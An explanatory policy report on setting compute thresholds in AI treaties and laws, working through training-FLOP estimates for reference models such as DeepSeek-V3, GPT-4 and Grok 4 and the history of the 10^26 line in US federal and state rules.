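# Anchoring AI Treaty Compute Tiers to the Training Compute of Existing Frontier Models

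## What is a compute tier, and how can it be anchored to a known model?

A compute tier is a legal category for AI models, defined by how much arithmetic it takes to train them. Developers have no special duties until training passes a set amount, after which they may have to notify a regulator or test the model for dangerous abilities. Some draft treaties also set a higher limit that nobody may exceed. The line between two tiers is usually a power of ten. The European Union's AI Act has a line at 10^25 operations, and a 2023 US executive order, which President Trump later revoked, had one at 10^26. Treaty proposals generally set lower lines. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed these proposals and found lines from 10^21 to 10^25.

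Drafters mostly based these numbers on existing models rather than on a theory of when AI becomes dangerous. A model used this way, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 or DeepSeek-V3 (released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in December 2024), is a reference model. People have used it and have some idea of what it can do. If they also know how much computation its training took, they can turn "about as powerful as this one" into a number for a treaty.

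### Counting the arithmetic

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a computer adjusts gradually as it processes the training data. The computer does this by multiplying and adding numbers with fractional parts. These calculations are called floating-point operations, or FLOP, and training compute is the total number of them used in training.

Total training compute is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures how fast a chip works. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled and FLOP per second to its speed. In an example from *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), an Nvidia A100 chip can perform 312 trillion operations per second and would complete about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at that rate.

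There are two common ways to work out the total for a real model. One starts from the design of the model and the amount of data:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the fragments of text, often a word or part of a word, that the model reads. An appendix to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, explains where the 6 comes from. When the model makes a prediction, each parameter in use takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. Working backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change takes about twice as many operations, or four, which brings the total to six.

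DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, but its design sends each token through only a small part of the model, so that 37 billion are active at a time. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Hence:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gives the same sum, rounded to 3 × 10^24, in *What went into training DeepSeek-R1*. The sum uses only active parameters. Using all 671 billion would give about 6 × 10^25, which is eighteen times too high and would wrongly put the model above the European line.

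The other method starts from the hardware. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for companies that have to check their models against the AI Act, writes it as the number of chips, times the duration, times the peak speed of each chip, times utilisation. Utilisation is the share of the peak speed that the chips really achieve, and it is always well below 100%, partly because chips spend time waiting for data from one another. DeepSeek used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for about 55 days, or some 2.66 million chip-hours. Its engineers reported in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) that each chip achieved 385 trillion operations per second, 38.9% of a peak of roughly 989 trillion. So:

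(2.66 × 10^6 hours) × (3,600 seconds) × (989 × 10^12 FLOP per second) × 0.389 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP

The two answers differ by about an eighth. Most of the difference probably comes from the compute used for attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another. The shortcut with the 6 omits this compute, while the engineers' measurement includes it.

Agreement this close depends on pairing each utilisation figure with the peak speed used to calculate it. Epoch AI put the utilisation of the same run at about 23%, because it used the chip's peak speed for 8-bit numbers, which is higher than its peak for more precise ones. Both percentages are defensible, but multiplying DeepSeek's 38.9% by Epoch AI's peak speed gives 5.6 × 10^24, which is too high by more than half.

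A legal text also has to specify which operations count. The Commission wants the cumulative total, including the compute used for later fine-tuning and for any private synthetic data the developer generated for the model, including discarded samples. Heim and Koessler would count only the first large training run, because later training is usually small by comparison and downstream developers repeat it many times. The choice makes a modest difference for DeepSeek. Epoch AI estimated that the main round of reinforcement learning that helped turn V3 into the reasoning model R1 took 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP, which adds a little under a fifth to V3's training compute. That is less than the 30% error the Commission accepts in estimates.

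### Why one more zero matters

Each step in the exponent, called an order of magnitude, multiplies training compute by ten. At the pace of the V3 run, DeepSeek's cluster would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 17 days, 10^25 in five and a half months, and 10^26 in about four and a half years. Heim and Koessler put the cost of the chips at roughly $7 million for a run of 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for one of 10^26, at optimistic 2024 rental prices. They also reported that the compute used to train notable models had been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, compute takes about twenty months to grow tenfold, so adding a zero to a threshold in effect postpones the rule by that long.

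Changing a compute threshold by one power of ten can determine whether a treaty bans a model. DeepSeek-V3's training compute was about three times 10^24 FLOP, a third of 10^25 and a thirtieth of 10^26. A treaty that banned training above 10^24 FLOP would have made the model illegal to train, while a ban at either of the higher thresholds would not have applied to it.

### What the tiers require

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty that includes all the usual kinds of tier. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, and want to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at essentially all cognitive tasks) until it can be done safely.

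The draft treaty does not restrict developers below 10^22 FLOP. It allows training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP only under supervision. The state concerned must report the run beforehand to an international technical body, with the code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and the technical body can order a pause if the model begins to show worrying abilities. The draft prohibits training above 10^24 FLOP, though the technical body may grant exceptions for uses such as medical technology. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training, meaning further training of a finished model, so that nobody can substantially upgrade models that existed before the treaty.

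The draft also ties these totals to chip speed by requiring monitoring of every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and Scher and colleagues calculate that they would need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. An unmonitored owner could therefore easily cross the lower threshold but would find it impractical to reach the upper one.

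Scholefield and colleagues describe several other proposals with a tier in which only a joint international laboratory may train. In one, by Tolga Bilge, that tier starts at 10^23 and an outright ban starts at 2.5 × 10^25. The European and American lines trigger duties such as notification, testing and security measures, but forbid nothing by themselves. Here, a "reporting line" is a line like these, above which training or release remains possible under conditions, and a "cap" is a line above which training is prohibited.

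Reporting thresholds and caps can be set at different levels because mistakes in setting them have different consequences. If a reporting threshold is too low, some companies do paperwork for harmless models, but the regulator can examine a model and release it from further duties. Under the EU AI Act, for example, a provider whose model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP may argue that it poses no systemic risk. If a cap is too low, models that would have been useful are never trained, so the regulator cannot examine them and the world loses their benefits. A cap that is too high may fail to prevent the harm it was meant to prevent.

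Heim and Koessler conclude that a crude measure should trigger light, reversible duties, and that, all else equal, stricter requirements call for a higher threshold. This is almost guaranteed within a single treaty, because the authorities want to know about runs before they reach the cap. It does not hold across instruments: Scher and colleagues' cap is a tenth of the European reporting threshold. The disagreement arises mostly because all else is not equal. Heim and Koessler weigh burdens on companies and regulators against the chance of missing a risky model. Scher and colleagues believe that a single model on the wrong side of the threshold could lead to human extinction, so they give little weight to the loss of some useful products. That belief is a reason to accept a low cap, which readers who do not share it will find hard to justify.

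### Why rules count compute at all

Regulators would like to limit what a model can do. The main reason they cannot, which MIRI gives in a post explaining the numbers in its draft, is that a model's capabilities become known only after training, when it may be too late to contain it. Compute can be known earlier, because a developer chooses the number of parameters and tokens and reserves the chips before a run begins. With millions of dollars at stake, the developer also has good reason to calculate it carefully. Outsiders can check the figure because large training runs need thousands of specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain, and a company that rents out chips can confirm how many ran and for how long without seeing the customer's code or data. Because compute costs money, a high enough threshold also exempts universities and small firms.

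Training compute is an imperfect proxy for risk. Models trained with more compute tend to make fewer prediction errors, models with fewer errors tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to pose more risk, but Heim and Koessler stress that none of these correlations is tight. Better methods also keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability.

### Three places to put a line

Relative to the models that exist, a drafter can put the line just above them, below them, or wherever danger is estimated to begin.

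A threshold just above current models exempts everything already built and covers the next, larger generation. Heim and Koessler consider this the right position if a regulator believes that no current model has worrying abilities, even after post-training has drawn out its full abilities. To set the threshold, the drafter needs to know the training compute of the largest existing models, which developers often keep secret. The drafter also needs some confidence that those models will stay harmless as people find better ways to enhance them. In July 2024 Heim and Koessler counted 10^26 as above the frontier, meaning the most advanced models of the time, but a fixed threshold falls to the frontier and then below it as training runs grow.

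If the line is set below current models, the secret figures for the largest models matter less, because those models are over the line on any estimate. The drafter instead needs good figures for smaller models, evidence that models of that size are harmless, and a forecast of how much more capable they will become as methods improve. The drafter also has to decide what to do about models that are already above the line. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 that had passed 10^24 by mid-2025, many of them open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. No treaty can recall those models, so Scher and colleagues propose a separate limit on post-training.

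Drawing the line at an estimated danger point is the most natural approach, but it requires the most knowledge. The drafter has to name a dangerous ability, such as doing AI research without human help, and estimate the compute at which it appears. Such forecasts rely mainly on scaling laws, which are observed relationships between training compute and a model's prediction error. MIRI points out that prediction error means little on its own, so forecasters have to connect it to test scores, and those scores to what a model can do in the world. It also notes that scaling laws assume fixed methods and data quality, while both are improving fast. MIRI thinks nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take, so it chose a line below current models. A reference model can still provide a lower bound for the danger point. If DeepSeek-V3 is harmless, the danger point for models built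 with the same methods is presumably above 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, though it could be two or a thousand times that figure.

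## How much compute did the reference models use, and how sure are the figures?

DeepSeek-V3 is a convenient reference model because DeepSeek published nearly all the details needed to calculate its training compute. Most companies with larger models have not published these details. OpenAI has not said how much compute it used to train GPT-4, and the usual figure of about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP is an outside estimate by Epoch AI.

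The table below lists the models that matter most in arguments about where to set compute thresholds. "Disclosed" means the developer published the total, or enough to calculate it without guessing. "Estimated" means somebody had to fill in at least one missing quantity. All of the estimates originate with Epoch AI. Four are in its list of models above 10^25 FLOP or in *Compute-intensive models*, its table of notes on individual models. The other two come second-hand from *Power & grid demand*, a web page on data-centre electricity that republished Epoch AI's numbers in June 2026.

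| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | Disclosed |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Estimated, *Compute-intensive models* |
| Inflection-2 (Inflection AI) | November 2023 | about 1.0 × 10^25 | Disclosed |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google DeepMind) | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | Estimated, Epoch AI |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Disclosed |
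| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Disclosed (inputs to the sum) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | about 4 × 10^24, including V3 | Estimated, Scher and colleagues, from Epoch AI's data |
| Grok-3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Estimated, Epoch AI |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25, later about 4 × 10^26 | Estimated, Epoch AI; later figure from *Power & grid demand* |
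| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | about 5 × 10^26 | Estimated, Epoch AI |
| gpt-oss-120B (OpenAI) | August 2025 | about 5 × 10^24 | Estimated, Scher and colleagues, from Epoch AI's data |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | about 6 × 10^25 | Estimated, *Power & grid demand* |

GPT-4.5 has two figures because Epoch AI's evidence conflicts. The lower figure, which is below 10^26 FLOP, comes from the model's test scores. In a separate analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated that 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips ran for 90 to 165 days. At 40% utilisation, that gives 1.2 × 10^26 to 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP. This hardware-based estimate is probably more reliable than the one from test scores, and its whole range is above 10^26.

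Very little information is available on the training compute of the largest models of 2026. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, by then over a year old, as the largest known training run, though someone had probably trained a larger model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew during 2025 from the equivalent of 386,000 H100 chips to 1.7 million. A fifth of the year-end capacity, running for three months at 40% utilisation, would perform about 10^27 FLOP. This figure shows only what OpenAI could have done, but a drafter who wants to set a line "just above the frontier" currently has little other evidence to use.

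### How Epoch AI estimates a secret run

If a developer publishes the total, Epoch AI uses that figure. Otherwise, as Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains, it preferably calculates the total from the model's parameters and training tokens, and uses the hardware method only if it has to. The hardware method often requires guessing the utilisation, usually at between 30% and 50%.

Even for a well-documented model, the two methods can disagree. Meta stated that Llama 3.1 70B used over 15 trillion tokens and 7 million H100-hours. *Compute-intensive models* gives estimates of 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP from the tokens and 9.98 × 10^24 FLOP from the chip-hours, assuming 40% utilisation. Epoch AI used their geometric mean, 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP. If it had used only the hardware method and assumed 41% utilisation, its estimate would have exceeded the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

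Epoch AI estimated GPT-4's training compute from press and online reports of the number of chips and the length of the run. It gives a 90% probability that the true value lies between 8.2 × 10^24 and 4.4 × 10^25. The bottom of that range is below the European threshold of 10^25, so it is possible, though unlikely, that GPT-4 never crossed the threshold.

Some estimates also depend on other estimates. xAI said that Grok-2 used more compute than GPT-4 and that Grok-3 used around 15 times as much as Grok-2. Epoch AI combined these statements with the training time of a cluster of 100,000 H100s to estimate Grok-3's compute. For Grok 4, Epoch AI assumed a further increase over Grok-3 and arrived at 246 million H100-hours, while warning that xAI's public statements are often vague. To reach 5 × 10^26 FLOP in that many hours, the chips would have to run at 57% of their 16-bit peak, or 29% of their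 8-bit peak. At a more typical 30% to 50% of the 16-bit peak, the total would be 2.6 × 10^26 to 4.4 × 10^26 FLOP. Grok 4 is above 10^26 on any of these assumptions, but a threshold of 4 × 10^26 might or might not cover it.

When there is no usable information about a model's hardware or data, Epoch AI estimates its training compute from its test scores. For each test, it fits an S-shaped curve relating score to compute, using models whose compute is known. It then finds the compute that corresponds to the model's score on each curve and takes the median across tests. To keep the comparison fair, it uses only models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

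Epoch AI tested this method by hiding the true figures for several known models and trying to recover them. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. For Qwen2.5 72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold of 10^25, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which is below it.

Estimating training compute from test scores has two further problems. Better methods let newer models reach the same score with less training compute, so the curve tends to overstate how much they used. Epoch AI declined to estimate Gemini 2.0 Pro this way for that reason. It also declined to use the method for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which do better on tests partly by using more compute when they answer.

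These estimates are also circular. Epoch AI inferred the compute from the models' performance, so it tells researchers to leave the estimates out of any study of how compute relates to performance. A treaty drafter who wants to turn "as capable as GPT-4o" into a number of FLOP is doing something close to such a study. The figure of 3.8 × 10^25 for GPT-4o is roughly the compute a developer with Llama-era methods would have needed to match it, which is different from what OpenAI used, though it may still be useful when setting a cap.

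Epoch AI summarises the uncertainty in three labels. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 either way, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of about 31, all as 90% intervals. Taken literally, the "Speculative" label on Gemini Ultra allows anything from 1.6 × 10^24, half of DeepSeek-V3, to 1.6 × 10^27, three times Grok 4. This range is probably too wide, because the label describes whichever is least certain of compute, parameters and dataset size, and GPT-4 has the same label despite its much narrower interval for compute. The labels also differ between Epoch AI's pages. ByteDance's Doubao-pro is "high-precision" on the list of models above 10^25 but "Speculative" in the notes, where the number of tokens comes from a rough conversion of 50 terabytes of text.

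### What a fivefold error does to a line

A drafter in 2024 who wanted a cap just above DeepSeek-V2, the predecessor of V3, could have set it far too high if DeepSeek had kept the model's training details secret. V2 used about 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP, but the estimate based on its test scores in Epoch AI's check was 4.6 × 10^24, nearly five times too high. A drafter who trusted that estimate might have set the cap at 5 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek could then have trained V3, which used more than three times as much compute as V2, and stayed well under the cap. Epoch AI puts the growth in training compute for frontier language models at about fivefold a year, so the error would have been equal to roughly a year of growth.

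An error in the other direction would have produced an estimate of about 2 × 10^23 and a cap only slightly higher. V2 itself would have used more than four times the permitted compute, as would many models the drafter never meant to ban.

A threshold set well away from its reference models can tolerate much larger errors in the compute estimates. Scher and colleagues describe DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, at about 4 and 5 × 10^24, as only slightly above their proposed cap of 10^24, but both models would still exceed it if the estimates were too high by a factor of three. The European threshold is about half the estimate for GPT-4, so GPT-4 would fall below it if that estimate were too high by a factor of a little over two.

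### What counts as training

Even a developer with perfect records cannot report a single correct compute total until someone specifies which compute to count. The main rules and proposals differ on this, so the same model can exceed a given threshold under one rule but not under another.

**Number format.** Computers can store a fractional number in 32, 16 or 8 bits. Fewer bits make the arithmetic faster but less precise, and developers have moved towards shorter formats over time. The AI Act counts every floating-point operation, whatever the length of the numbers. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier models, sets a threshold at 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations" and doesn't adjust for length. Epoch AI doesn't adjust for it either. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil's 2023 draft treaty for a global compute cap states its limits in 32-bit operations. MIRI's draft uses the 16-bit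 equivalent or the raw count, whichever is higher.

DeepSeek did most of DeepSeek-V3's training in 8-bit numbers, so the model's total depends heavily on how operations are counted. The raw count is 3.3 × 10^24, which is over a 10^24 line under the MIRI rule. If four 8-bit operations count as one 32-bit operation, which is the simplest conversion, the total falls to about 8 × 10^23, below the line. Some of the training used longer formats, which would bring the converted total back up to somewhere near 10^24. Under the "whichever is higher" clause in MIRI's draft, a 32-bit operation counts as two but an 8-bit operation still counts as one, so a developer gains no extra room by switching to shorter numbers.

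**Later training.** SB 53 counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications along with the initial training run. The Commission's cumulative total also includes them, but Heim and Koessler's count does not. Until recently the difference was small. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models before late 2024 used about 100 times more compute in the initial run than in post-training. Developers then found ways to make post-training effective at larger scales, which Epoch AI estimates let them cut the compute for the initial run roughly tenfold for the same performance.

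Epoch AI put the extra training for OpenAI's first reasoning models at between 1% and 30% of the base model's compute. If Alibaba's post-training of Qwen2.5 72B had been at the top of that range, the model's total would have risen from 7.9 × 10^24 to 1.03 × 10^25. That would have put it over the European threshold by the Commission's count, which includes post-training, but not by Heim and Koessler's, which excludes it. Excluding post-training looks harder to defend each year, since some of developers' largest recent gains have come from it.

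**Synthetic data.** Developers often use one model to write training material for another. The Commission counts the compute used to generate such data unless the data is public. Epoch AI raises the harder question of whether the second model's total should also include the compute used to train the first. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether GPT-5 learned from data written by GPT-4.5. If it did, and a rule counted all of GPT-4.5's training compute toward GPT-5, GPT-5's total would rise from about 6 × 10^25 to more than 4 × 10^26 on the higher estimate for GPT-4.5, which would put it over the Californian threshold. Such a rule would stop developers from hiding a large training run behind a small one, but it would also count the large run again for every model trained on the larger model's output.

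**Failed and experimental runs.** Epoch AI's figures cover only the final run that produced the released model. Epoch AI found from media reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or to serving users. SB 53 refers to the training of a particular model, so on a plain reading an abandoned run does not count towards the next one. This makes sense for judging what a model can do, because a failed run contributes nothing to the next model's parameters. It is less satisfactory for a treaty that aims to stop progress altogether, since a developer could run a hundred experiments just below the cap and learn from all of them.

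Thousands of people fine-tune open-weight models, and a regulator needs to know when the result counts as a new model. The Commission's guidelines generally treat a company as the provider of a new model if it modifies an existing one using more than a third of that model's original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than was used to train Inflection-2. SB 53 sets no such fraction, and its total includes the compute of the earlier model that a developer builds on. MIRI's separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training is far stricter than either. The main round of reinforcement learning that produced DeepSeek-R1 used about six times that limit.

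These differences affect where to set the threshold as well as how to enforce it. Epoch AI's count is narrower than the European rule's because it excludes experiments and records fine-tuning separately from training compute. A treaty that uses an Epoch AI figure but counts compute more broadly would set a stricter threshold than its drafters intended.

### How many models are above each line

Epoch AI has not published a count of models above 10^24. In May 2025 it knew of at least 324 models above 10^23, so Scher and colleagues' range of 50 to 100 above 10^24 by the middle of that year is plausible. The first model clearly over 10^24 was probably Google's PaLM, from April 2022. Its 540 billion parameters and 780 billion training tokens give about 2.5 × 10^24. Megatron-Turing NLG, which Microsoft and Nvidia announced six months earlier, comes to a little under 10^24 by the same formula.

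GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models above that threshold, counting each base model once and ignoring its variants. Eight of these have no numerical estimate. Epoch AI included OpenAI's o3, for example, because it was probably built on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o and because OpenAI had enough chips. Epoch AI thought another 22 models were below the threshold but could not rule them out, so the true number could have been as high as 55, or higher if some models were unannounced.

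The same list was still on Epoch AI's site in November 2026, and secondary sites don't offer a reliable update. Tech Jacks Solutions' *12 AI Models Now Exceed the EU AI Act's Systemic Risk Threshold* attributed a count of 12 to Epoch AI in April 2026. In May, *Frontier Compute Grew 44x Annually*, from the same site, reported more than 30 and described this as a surge in under two weeks. Epoch AI had already found more than 30 a year earlier, so the surge cannot be real. The count of 12 may cover only a subset of models.

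The first model above 10^26 was Grok-3, in February 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 also exceeded that level that month if the higher estimate of its compute is right. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list has only two models with estimates above 10^26, Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and the range for Claude Opus 4 starts at 5 × 10^25. Adding Grok 4 and the higher figure for GPT-4.5 makes four. This count includes only models whose compute outsiders have estimated, and the total by the end of 2026 is almost certainly larger. Epoch AI's median forecast in 2025 was about 30 by the start of 2027.

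### What a treaty body would need to know

Most of this uncertainty comes from secrecy, and developers could remove it by disclosing a fairly short list of facts. For each reference model, a treaty body would need the total and active parameter counts, the number of tokens (including repeats), the type and number of chips, and the hours they ran. It would also need the number format, the measured utilisation, the peak speed used to calculate that utilisation, and the name of any earlier model that the reference model built on or learned from. Post-training and synthetic data should be listed separately so that the body can recalculate the total if the parties change the counting rule.

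DataHub's copy of Epoch AI's database already lists separate columns for post-training compute, the compute used to generate synthetic data, and upper and lower bounds, so recording these figures would not require a new kind of record.

With both sets of inputs, inspectors could calculate total compute from the tokens and from the chip-hours. For DeepSeek-V3, the two results differ by about an eighth. For Llama 3.1 70B, the total from chip-hours is nearly 60% higher than the total from tokens, and an inspector would want to know why before using the model to set a threshold. The body could keep the inputs confidential and publish only the total.

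OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, and any treaty that uses it as a reference would depend on OpenAI's willingness to open its training records. Without those records, the parties could disagree by a factor of five about how much compute "the level of GPT-4" means, so they would do better to write a number of FLOP into the text.

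## Why did American rules draw their line just above the models of the day?

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, the order introduced the first working compute threshold. Companies training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations had to report to the federal government. The threshold was nearly five times Epoch AI's estimate of the training compute of GPT-4, the most capable public model at the time, and more than twice the top of that estimate's 90% range.

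The order (Federal Register, 2023) required a company to report its training plans, who held the finished model's parameters, and how the company protected them from theft. The company also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous, such as help with a biological weapon or copy itself to other computers.

A second line, for hardware, required owners to report any cluster in a single data centre with a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second, which is about 100,000 H100 chips at their 16-bit peak. At 40% utilisation, it would reach 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. A cluster half that size would take two months and fall below the hardware line, but its owner would still have to report the training run. The order also required the Commerce Department to propose rules under which American cloud companies would report foreign customers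 training models above 10^26 FLOP. Models trained mainly on biological sequence data had a separate line at 10^23 FLOP.

The 10^26 figure was a stopgap. The order was aimed at "dual-use foundation models", which it defined as models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. The Secretary of Commerce had to turn this definition into technical conditions and update them regularly, and 10^26 applied only until the first conditions were set. Nobody had a better test ready. In *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far*, Henshall (2023) reported the view of Paul Scharre, of the think tank Center for a New American Security, that experts did not know how to define a sufficiently dangerous model.

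### Leaving GPT-4 out on purpose

Scharre, who had attended a White House briefing on the order, told Henshall that an official there said the administration had set the line to leave out current models but probably catch the next generation of state-of-the-art ones. The order gives no reason for the 10^26 threshold, so this second-hand remark is the best available evidence of how the administration chose it. Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order*, a law firm's briefing, relies on the same remark to answer whether the order covered any existing model.

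A line just above existing models is easy for a government to introduce. No company had to do anything about a product already on sale, and only companies that could afford a training run several times larger than GPT-4's had to prepare for the new duty.

Those few companies were also unlikely to sue. The administration relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president influence industry for national security. Charles Blanchard, a former general counsel of the US Air Force, told Henshall that using the Act to force disclosure was "very aggressive" and that developers might challenge it in court. He thought they probably wouldn't, because almost all of them were already working with the government on AI safety. A line at 10^24 would have covered more companies that could have sued.

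Such a rule has the drawback that it covers no finished models at first, but the administration had reason to expect that to change soon. Henshall cited Epoch AI's finding that the compute used to train AI models had been doubling every six months. At that pace, training compute would grow from GPT-4's level to 10^26 in 13 or 14 months, so a model released in the spring of 2024 should have crossed the line.

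The "next generation" of models that the official expected to catch mostly stayed below the line. Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Llama 3.1 405B both came out after the order and were among the most capable models of their time, but on Epoch AI's figures, Gemini used half the compute needed to reach the line and Llama used 38%. The first model known to have crossed it was Grok-3, in February 2025.

The order still had some effect during the wait, because companies had to report once they planned to train a covered model. On January 26, 2024, two days before the order's deadline, Commerce sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. The government could therefore learn about a run above 10^26 before anyone had finished one. But Helen Toner, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Henshall it was "totally unclear" what would happen if a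 company reported that its model had failed a safety test.

### From Commerce's proposal to the order's revocation

In September 2024 Commerce proposed replacing the one-off survey with a permanent rule (Federal Register, 2024). Companies would report every quarter on their current work and their plans for the next six months. A company that no longer met the conditions would keep filing until it had sent seven quarterly reports with nothing new in them. Commerce estimated that the rule would cover at most about 15 companies.

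It also expected to update the technical conditions as technology advanced. Morrison Foerster had predicted that questions about which models the order covered would become moot once Commerce did so. But a year after the order, Commerce's proposal kept the model line at 10^26 operations and the cluster line at 10^20 operations per second, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024). The proposal raised the networking speed at which a cluster counted from 100 to 300 gigabits per second.

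Commerce never finalized the rule. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, and Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* describes the move as part of a lighter approach to AI regulation. Commerce used 10^26 again that month in an export rule, the AI Diffusion Framework.

The federal reporting duty ended about a month before xAI released Grok-3, the first model known to exceed the duty's threshold. xAI presumably did much of the training while the order was still in force, so it may have had to report the run. Commerce treats such information as confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the duty worked in the case where it is most likely to have applied.

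### The same number in California and New York

State legislators had already begun to copy the federal threshold of 10^26. California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill with the same threshold, in February 2024, and two later state laws also use it.

| State law | Condition besides 10^26 FLOP | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Training cost above $100 million | Safety plan, ability to shut the model down, outside audits | Vetoed in September 2024 |
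| SB 53 (California) | Developer's annual revenue above $500 million, for the fullest duties | Published safety framework, reports on new models and serious incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Training cost above $100 million as first passed; developer's annual revenue above $500 million as amended | Similar to SB 53 | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect in January 2027 |

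Wiener gave a reason for exempting existing models, which the official at the White House briefing had not done, at least in Scharre's account. KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*, a 2024 Associated Press story, reports Wiener's argument. He wrote that existing public models had been tested for highly hazardous capabilities and that, on current evidence, they could not cause critical harm. A line at 10^26 was a clear way to exempt them from the bill's testing requirements. On this view, the line separates tested models from untested ones, and compute roughly measures how far a new model goes beyond those already tested.

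The cost condition in SB 1047 could have raised the line. At the 2024 chip prices that Heim and Koessler used, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, so a developer could have gone somewhat past 10^26 before the bill applied. The effective line would have risen further as chips became cheaper. At higher 2024 prices, a run of 10^26 FLOP would already have cost more than $100 million, so the condition would have made no difference at first.

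A revenue condition has a different effect because it applies to the company, not the model. It exempts a well-funded start-up with a very large model and few customers from the fullest duties, even though that model could be as dangerous as any other company's.

Exempting every existing model did not prevent a fight over SB 1047. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz asked on a podcast what would happen if curing cancer turned out to require a model of size 10^26. That would be a serious objection to a cap, but SB 1047 would have let developers train such a model if they took precautions. Horowitz also objected to the assumption that only a few big companies would make the most capable models and that they would accept whatever regulators demanded.

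Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In his veto message, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, while smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same 10^26 line and is open to the same objection. The main change was that SB 53 relies mostly on publication and reporting, while SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and let the state sue them if they failed. The duties therefore seem to have mattered more to the outcome than the position of the line. Two bills are a small sample, though, and the expert report on frontier AI that Newsom commissioned in between may also have influenced him.

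In 2023, a threshold of 10^26 exempted every existing model. When Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, Grok-3 and Grok 4 were above that threshold and other leading models were below it, by Epoch AI's estimates.

### The 2026 federal order has no compute line

In June 2026 the federal government again addressed which models to examine before release, this time without counting FLOP. Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), applies to "covered frontier models," which it defines by their cybersecurity ability. It directs officials to develop a classified set of tests. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, then determines when a model should count as covered.

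Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Taking part is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence for new models.

The White House completed the detailed framework in August 2026 but had still not published it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders know about its contents from leaks. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) says the framework reportedly covers closed-source models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks, but one of Nolan's sources said officials had not made clear what counts as state of the art or as a national security risk. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*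 (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy who said it excludes open-weight models entirely.

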